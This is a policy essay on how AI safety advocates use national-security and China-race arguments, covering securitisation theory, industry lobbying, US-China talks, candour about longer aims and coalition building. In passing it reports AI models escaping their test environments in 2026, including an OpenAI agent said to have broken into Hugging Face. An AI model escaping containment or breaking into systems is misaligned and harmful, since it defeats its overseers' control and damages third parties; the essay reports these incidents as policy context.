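When Brian Mast said that the Chip Security Act was about winning an AI arms race, he helped the safety groups that support the bill. He may also have sped up the race they fear, because people who think they are in a race tend to hurry. The risk that such arguments speed up AI development is probably real, but companies that want contracts and lighter regulation have done much more to create it than safety advocates have. The risk is also greater when advocates warn about China, which gives officials a reason to go faster, than when they warn about accidents, which gives officials a reason to be careful.

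### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, a speaker with some authority, such as a minister or a general, declares that something valuable will not survive without action. The speaker asks an audience, such as a parliament or the public, to accept measures it would normally reject, such as secrecy or emergency powers. This is only a "securitising move" until the audience agrees, after which officials can treat the issue as too urgent for normal debate. Buzan and his colleagues generally thought it better to return issues to ordinary politics.

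In January 2025, just after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang bought a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The advertisement linked to a five-point plan. Wang ran Scale AI, which had a $249 million deal with the Defense Department.

Safety advocates can present either AI itself or China as the threat. The Center for AI Safety named AI in its 2023 statement on extinction, but its advocacy arm named China when it endorsed the Chip Security Act. The obvious response to a threat from AI is to control it or slow it down, while the obvious response to a threat from China is to build AI before China does.

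### The charge against security arguments

Critics think that advocates who invoke China undo their own work, in four steps:

1. Advocates win support for a safety measure by arguing that it would hold China back.
2. The argument also strengthens the belief that America and China are racing towards advanced AI.
3. People who believe this come to see testing and regulation as delays that help China, and talks with Beijing as naive.
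4. Chinese leaders notice, and speed up because they think America is racing.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites a 2018 argument by two Cambridge researchers, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, that describing AI development as a race carries risks in addition to those of an actual race. They feared that this description would lead developers to neglect safety and would make conflict more likely, and they looked for ways of describing AI that would encourage countries to work together.

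There is good evidence that people use the story as the third step describes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that both American parties accept the need to beat China, and that fear of falling behind has become a powerful argument against regulation. Democrats tend to add that good rules can help innovation. So even supporters of regulation have to show that it will not slow anyone down.

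The fourth step is more speculative. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted.

### How companies used the China argument

In 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors traced how the technology industry had used this story, and one of them summarised the work for Transformer. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is another name for general AI) and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. When the Trump administration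 asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

Opponents of California's SB 1047 used the same argument in 2024. The bill would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of their use. A year later he signed California's current law on frontier developers, while a group that Meta funds was running advertisements about the race with China. People who use the argument do not always win, and when they do, it's hard to say how much the argument mattered.

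People connected with AI safety also spread the story. Transformer names Dario Amodei and two organizations that Open Philanthropy funded, RAND and CSET. Open Philanthropy's successor is Transformer's main funder, so Transformer had no obvious reason to exaggerate the AI safety network's role.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a race partly on safety grounds, saying that a large lead would leave more room for error. In the section of Situational Awareness titled *The Free World Must Prevail*, he asks whether free countries can stay ahead and whether they will "avoid self-destruction along the way". He then started an investment fund that reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy companies, chips and data centres. Investors in those industries gain from a race whether or not anyone uses the lead to be careful.

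### Is China racing?

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race to AGI a "dangerous fiction". Transformer gives several pieces of evidence about Chinese policy:

- **Plans.** The government's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through existing industries. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI.
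- **Computing power.** The government has made no concerted effort to bring the country's AI chips together, as it would probably have to for a state project to build AGI.
- **Money.** Zhipu AI, one of the leading Chinese developers, has raised about $2 billion. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

The gap between large American and Chinese companies is also wide. Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, an average of roughly nine times Alibaba's annual figure each.

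China's AI spending is a poor guide to what it wants, because its companies have less capital and American export controls limit the chips they can buy. The lack of a central computing project is better evidence, since the government could start one with the chips already in the country. However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also cites a trillion-yuan investment announcement by the Bank of China and a report that the government had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States.

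Most likely, China's government wants a strong AI industry and some of its companies want AGI, but the state is not running an all-out race to build it. American policy that assumes such a race could therefore provoke one. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the US government published the AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made it very hard to argue for safety measures in China. This is only one anecdote, but it shows how American rhetoric could weaken the people in China whom safety advocates most need.

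### A prophecy that came true

Some people who talk about security are making predictions, which Leicht argues in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* can have the same effect as demands. He wrote it in March 2025, a week after *Superintelligence Strategy* came out. Dan Hendrycks, a leading safety advocate, wrote that essay with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had bought the advertisement.

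Leicht thought that many writers were treating a larger role for the security services as certain when there was little sign of it. Trump had recently announced Stargate, a $500 billion private plan to build computing power for OpenAI, and had talked almost entirely about civilian uses. But developers, defence contractors and safety advocates all had reasons to predict a shift towards military uses. Leicht suggested that Republicans would not regulate an ordinary commercial product but might want a strategic weapon to be reliable. Once enough influential people predict this shift, others rewrite their proposals to fit it, and eventually everyone is offering officials security policies.

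He warned that officials could then dismiss outside experts by citing secret information and make decisions out of public view. He also expected the change to be irreversible, raise the risk of conflict with countries shut out of the technology, weaken the American industry, and replace commercial competition with more reckless military competition.

Fifteen months later, the Commerce Department issued its directive against Anthropic. This fits Leicht's prediction, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the forecasters were right. The immediate cause was a model with an unusual ability to hack, and Leicht had acknowledged that an outside shock could bring in the security services. Earlier talk may have had more influence on the choice to use export law. His fear of secrecy was well founded, since the government's hacking tests are classified. His claim that securitisation is irreversible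 has not yet had a fair test, although the directive lasted only 18 days.

### Did safety talk lower military standards?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West make the harsher charge that safety organisations and AI companies have together weakened the standards for military systems. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

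Engineers who work on reactors or aircraft start from a limit on acceptable harm. Chauncey Starr, who pioneered the analysis of technological risk, thought that in a democracy experts should measure risks and society should decide which ones to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers turn such limits into requirements for particular parts. On one common scale, a protective system at the strictest level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

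Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers use established safety terms without the numbers that used to accompany them. A "safety case" used to mean a detailed argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for one specific use. Developers now use the term for claims that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", for example, without giving a probability or a specific use. Khlaaf and Myers West think that talk of existential risk and an arms race helped these looser methods spread. They complain that the Pentagon set up a task force to work out how to evaluate AI models, then replaced it with a unit for rapid experiments.

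Their engineering criticism is strong, because a general test of a model's abilities can't measure how often the model would mistake an ambulance for a tank in a particular targeting system. Their claim about the cause is weaker, because they do not show that safety groups changed the Pentagon's mind, and the Pentagon had its own reasons to want AI quickly. They also treat the idea of models acting on their own as speculation, which was easier to do in April 2025 than after the summer of 2026, when several models broke out of their test environments.

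### Arguing from security without naming an enemy

At least some safety groups had asked for much the same military standards that Khlaaf and Myers West want. In September 2020 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where Baum works, the Future of Life Institute, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley wrote to the national commission on AI that Schmidt chaired. Their *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020) accepted that America should try to keep its military and commercial edge, but most of the text concerned accidents, accidental wars and arms races.

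They asked the Pentagon to define a specific use for each AI system before developing it, and to test for rare failures that could start a war or kill large numbers of people. They wanted rewards for staff who found faults, and more emergency lines to rival governments. They also recommended regular talks on AI safety with competitors as well as allies. They mentioned AGI once, as a possibility that intelligence forecasters should take seriously because of its "tremendous risk and uncertainty".

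This is a securitising move of a kind, but it names accidents and haste as the threat. The commission's response was mixed. Its final report in 2021 called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. It also urged the United States to affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from China and Russia. The commissioners may have reached that view on their own. Still, the recommendation shows that people who believed firmly in competition with China could also worry about losing control of their own AI systems.

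### What can rivals safely share?

Countries can cooperate with a rival on AI safety without helping it build better AI. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) considered the risk that joint safety research could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or let the rival do harm, for example by planting a flaw in shared software. These risks vary greatly with the subject. Tests for whether a model can help make biological weapons are a poor choice because they draw on secret knowledge about them. Bucknall and colleagues found shared safety protocols and methods of verifying agreements more suitable.

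The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, doubts that agreements with China can work. NIPP (2026) argues that American courts would make American companies obey any rules, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that nobody in China did. A country that is behind also gains if everyone else slows down. This is a serious objection to an agreement that nobody can verify, but it does not apply to joint research on verification, which would make cheating harder for both sides.

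### Would there be a race anyway?

Defenders of security arguments say the rivalry came before the arguments. In July 2017, China announced a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Two months later, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would lead the world (*AGI Safety Literature Review*, 2018). But companies were already using competition with China as an argument in 2017, so the order of events can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the competition.

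Politicians also use the race to justify decisions they have already made. Trump repealed Biden's AI order on the day DeepSeek released R1, but he had promised to do so well before then. David Sacks then cited R1 as evidence that the repeal was right. Because the promise came first, this repeal should not be counted as a case of the race causing deregulation.

Researchers could get more useful evidence by giving congressional staff the same safety rule with different reasons, some about China and some about accidents, and then asking for their views on other measures, such as a delay for testing or talks with Beijing. If the China version lowered support for those measures, that would be direct evidence for the third step of the charge. To test the fourth step, researchers could check whether Chinese spending and secrecy increase after bursts of American rhetoric or only after new export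 controls. China's five-year plan came eight months after Washington declared a race for dominance, and its line on general AI was still cautious, which suggests that words alone have had a limited effect. The chip controls, however, have clearly given China a reason to build its own chip industry.

Safety advocates are also only a small share of the people who argue from national security. Leading the Future, an industry-backed political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour its agenda, also warns of China's ambitions. But safety advocates may be unusually persuasive, because legislators give more weight to support from unexpected allies. If they too say that America must build AI first, few people will be left to argue against it.

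A small increase in the chance of a race could also outweigh a much larger increase in a safety measure's chance of passing. Suppose a measure would remove 2% of the total risk, and mentioning China raises its chance of passing by ten percentage points. The expected benefit is 0.2% of the risk. Suppose also that an all-out race would increase the risk by 20%. Mentioning China then does more harm than good if it raises the chance of such a race by more than one percentage point. These numbers are invented, but advocates should not dismiss a one-point change just because nobody can measure it.

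### What the two governments did in 2026

Belief in an AI race does not rule out cooperation, as America and China showed in 2026. In the spring Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. By 16 September he had told Axios that the United States was open to discussing shared risks with China. A few days later the two governments proposed a way to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security, as Sedensky (2026) reports in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*.

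Trump and Xi then met for three days in Washington, where they agreed to set up the channel and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that two days before the next summit, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

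Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military operation that uses AI, which goes further than the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons. He said competition would not affect the agreement, but he also called America's lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

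So officials who believe in the race can still talk to the other side, and security worries gave them a topic. The September proposal followed the summer's break-ins by American models, and a government has an interest in learning quickly whether such an attack is an accident.

However, a warning channel and a human in the chain of command do not delay either country's next model. When Xi called for cooperation on safety in Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The race may not be his only reason, since he has also resisted binding rules at home. The planned talks on assessing models before deployment could be a harder test of cooperation. The two countries could compare methods without slowing development, but an agreement to hold back a model until it passed would require each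 to accept a delay and trust the other to do the same.

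## How open should advocates be about the longer aim?

A lawmaker who wants to track chips to beat China may have allies who hope the same records will one day help stop large training runs in America. Those allies don't have to explain all their motives to the lawmaker, but they should never deny the longer aim, and they should mention it whenever it might change the lawmaker's decision. Keeping quiet has also become less useful. Opponents have accused safety advocates of a hidden agenda since 2023, and by late 2026 some members of Congress were naming loss of control as a danger in their press releases.

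### Openness, silence and denial

Advocates with two reasons for a policy can state both, as Avellar and Grunewald did in their manual for export officials. They can also state only the reason their partner shares and stay silent about the other, which is harder to judge. Or they can deny having the other reason, which is a lie and would wrong the partner even if the policy were excellent.

The moral argument for silence is that nobody in politics lists every motive. A senator who praises ethanol for reducing oil imports rarely mentions also wanting corn growers' votes. A location check also catches the same smugglers whatever its supporters' longer aim, so an official can judge the policy without knowing that aim.

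Besides supporting a policy, advocates often draft clauses, supply evidence and recommend one design over another. The argument against silence is that the longer aim can influence all of this work, and officials can't allow for that influence if they don't know about the aim.

One test is whether a partner would still agree after learning the longer aim. An export official who wants smugglers caught almost certainly would. Brian Mast, who supports the Chip Security Act to win an arms race, would probably still want chips tracked. But he might remove the optional record of every exported chip's location and user if he learned that some supporters wanted it for a treaty limiting American developers. By this test, advocates may keep quiet about their hopes for the tracking but should disclose what they hope the record will be used for.

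The test's weakness is that advocates apply it themselves and would like the answer to be yes. It may help them to imagine the partner reading their last grant application. A partner might also withdraw for a poor reason, such as believing that all AI safety groups want censorship. Advocates may find this unfair, but the partner still decides whom to work with.

### The charge of a hidden agenda

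In October 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) described a Politico investigation into Open Philanthropy, which funded much of the network that worked on chip controls. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators working most closely with Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had one. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI developers. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would restrain companies now.

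A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for such placements, but Lazzaro still called the influence covert. Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*, the institute's purpose was to bring technical knowledge into government, and most of its fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology. Open Philanthropy gave the institute $2.9 million to start, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

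"Covert" seems too strong, since Open Philanthropy published its grants and its reasons for caring about AI. But a voter who met one of these aides would not have known who paid the aide's salary, and publishing a grant in a database does not tell the people it affects. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog complained of a growing number of misconceptions, even among effective altruists, about what Open Philanthropy's catastrophic risk team funded and why.

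The suspicion had not gone away by September 2025, when Leicht wrote in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that senior officials in the Trump administration were tracking AI safety funding and dismissing much of the advice they could link to the main funders. In 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, published a report on donors connected to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the New York Post's summary, which puts the network's spending at $5.9 billion, including $611 million on candidates, "dark money groups" and AI safety organisations. Pixel Envy calls the Post's article deceptive. Coefficient Giving also spends heavily on global health, so the $5.9 billion total is a poor measure of the network's AI spending.

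### "Regulatory capture"

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, made a related charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was frightening people into supporting rules that would hurt smaller rivals. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off new demands for reform. Sacks reportedly suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*) and asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). When Dario Amodei proposed a law to pace AI development that November, Sacks again called the effort regulatory capture, according to Axios.

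Others share his view of the companies, though not necessarily of the remedy. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, responded to Amodei by saying that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and pay for politicians' campaigns, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

Advocates have several answers, of uneven quality:

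- **The rules would fall on the leaders.** The main bipartisan safety bill applies to large frontier developers, whereas captured rules are usually stricter for newcomers. This is a good answer for that bill, but companies can still shape the details.
- **Nobody can safely slow down alone.** Competition between American companies explains why a sincere one might ask for a law, though an insincere one would say the same.
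- **The other side has interests too.** The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) points to Sacks's own extensive investments in AI. The industry also has its own political fund, Leading the Future. This is relevant to whom to trust, but it doesn't show that the safety proposals are sound.

More openness would not have ended these attacks, because opponents also attack announced aims, but they cannot expose an aim that everyone already knows about.

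The practical case for openness is strongest for groups that expect to work with the same officials for years. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a proposal has a 40% chance of winning an official's support if the group is silent about its longer aim and a 30% chance if it is open. After each silent request, there is a 20% chance that the official discovers the aim and stops listening. Silence is better for a single proposal, but most policy groups expect to make more than one. Over four proposals, openness is slightly ahead, with 1.2 expected successes against 1.18, and over ten it leads by 3 to about 1.8.

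### One word, several meanings

People can also mislead each other without hiding anything. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes an example in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*. Between 2008 and 2018, he asked about thirty people what they meant by "consciousness". Their answers included the ability to examine their own thoughts, being awake, pleasure and pain, and a sense of where their limbs were. Almost all thought consciousness was valuable, and more than 80% seemed surprised by the other answers. The interviews were informal and Critch reported them from memory, so they are more useful as an illustration than as a survey.

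He calls a group formed this way a conflationary alliance. Its members unite around a word they understand differently, and the more meanings the word has, the more people can join. Such an alliance tends to resist clear definitions because a definition would split it.

In *Conflationary Alliances*, Critch suggests that "safety" and "alignment" may be words that allies share but understand differently. A parent may want AI safety so that a chatbot will not encourage a child's suicide, while a general wants weapons that obey orders and a researcher wants to prevent human extinction. Unlike the partners in an incompletely theorised agreement, they may not know that they disagree, so the first concrete proposal can come as a shock. Critch tries to build such alliances only where he is willing to say openly that people mean different things by the word. Most coalitions would lose little by following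 this modest rule.

### How wide should the coalition be?

The argument for a broad front starts from how few people campaign against extinction. About 300 people came to the largest protest that PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, had held. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a randomised trial by the Social Change Lab, in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Reading about human extinction did least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100.

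Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that safety advocates can't match the industry's money without allies who bring votes. He thinks the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, all of which he sees as symptoms of a few people holding power that nobody can hold to account. A broad coalition could also make advocates easier to trust. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, has said that outsiders can't easily tell how far to believe the field's stated motives, because acting on them tends to produce the same results as seeking power.

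Trippenbach and colleagues explain how such a front might reduce catastrophic risk. Anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to compulsory testing before release, outside audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against worse dangers. They compare this with how worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became a single environmental agenda. But they accept that a campaign could stop at parental controls or companies could portray it as a moral panic.

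Concern about jobs may also be harder to use than their message tests suggest. In their focus groups, people who feared for their jobs often thought it was up to them to retrain and rarely connected the problem with politics. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* found that political messages about AI's economic effects changed people's policy preferences as intended but made them less likely to take political action.

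Leicht thinks a mass movement would do more harm than good. A movement needs a demand that stays the same for years, but the useful demands in AI policy keep changing. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, a 2023 model, would now have an unworkable demand. Catastrophic risk is also so hard to measure that a movement would have no agreed way to tell when to change its demands. He expects anti-corporate or environmental causes to take over such a movement, and officials to discount genuine public concern once they learn that donors helped organise it. He would prefer separate groups with narrow causes, such as artists worried about copyright or young people worried about sexual images of children.

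The fight over state laws supports both sides. In 2025 an alliance ranging from trade unions to right-wing populists helped persuade 99 senators to reject a ban on state regulation of AI. A year later Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted a federal bill that would put duties on frontier developers but override some state laws. Leicht, in *The Flood*, reports that the safety group ARI attacked Trahan in advertisements linking the loss of state laws to murders and school shootings, without mentioning what the bill would do for safety. He liked the bill but doubts it would have passed even without the attack.

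ARI had serious reasons to oppose it, since states have passed the strongest American rules on frontier AI. But some viewers might have changed their minds if they had known about the safety provisions, so the advertisements do badly on the test of whether people would still agree if told. A coalition can put the same pressure on its members in smaller matters. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that safety advocates lose more than they gain by correcting people's mistaken worries about data centres. That may be true of a conversation at a protest, but advocates who never correct an ally may end up campaigning for a policy they think is wrong.

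Leicht's approach has its own problem with openness. In *Seductive Salience*, he recommends keeping policies that need precision, such as frontier safety rules, out of the public eye while experts and companies work out a compromise. He admits that the democratic objection "keeps me up", but answers that elected officials may try to solve a problem first and let voters judge the result. That answer is reasonable for drafting a technical standard, but much less so for deciding how much risk of catastrophe the public should bear.

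### Saying it openly in Congress

On 19 November 2026, 26 members of the House launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Seven were Republicans, although the White House opposes most AI regulation. Their announcement, quoted in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026), lists "loss of control over advanced systems" alongside catastrophic misuse and threats to national security. They cited a July incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

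That incident seems to have made open advocacy easier. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the focus-group message using it as a real example of harm appealed to conservative and liberal men and women alike. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 74% of Americans did not trust the leaders of AI companies and 91% wanted safety guardrails. But "guardrails" is another word with many meanings, and many of those people may not have been thinking of loss of control.

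Some of the bills before Congress address it directly. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes three with sponsors from both parties:

| Sponsors | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan | Make large developers publish how they handle risks, including catastrophic ones, and override state laws on AI development for three years |
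| Hawley and Blumenthal | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers, including loss of control |
| Lieu and Moran | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |

In September none of them had enough support to advance. Trump called the issue a "hoax", and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would lose America its edge over China. Republicans who wanted more oversight could still get others to listen by talking about security. *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026) reports that Senator Todd Young asked the administration that month for formal talks with AI developers, warning of attacks on hospitals and electric grids.

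Open advocacy has not yet replaced indirect advocacy. The chip measures, which supporters defended with arguments about China, reached the final text of the defence bill in December, while the bills on loss of control were still pending. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but Trump can veto the bills they pass.

Advocates now have less reason to use security arguments alone, though. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. The figure is a guess, but if it is even roughly right, many officials have never heard the longer aim explained, so they have not rejected it. Advocates could raise it with the seven Republicans in the caucus at little risk. However, joining a caucus requires almost nothing of a member of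 Congress. A vote for the Hawley and Blumenthal bill would show more commitment, because a Republican who supported it would have to disagree with the president in public.
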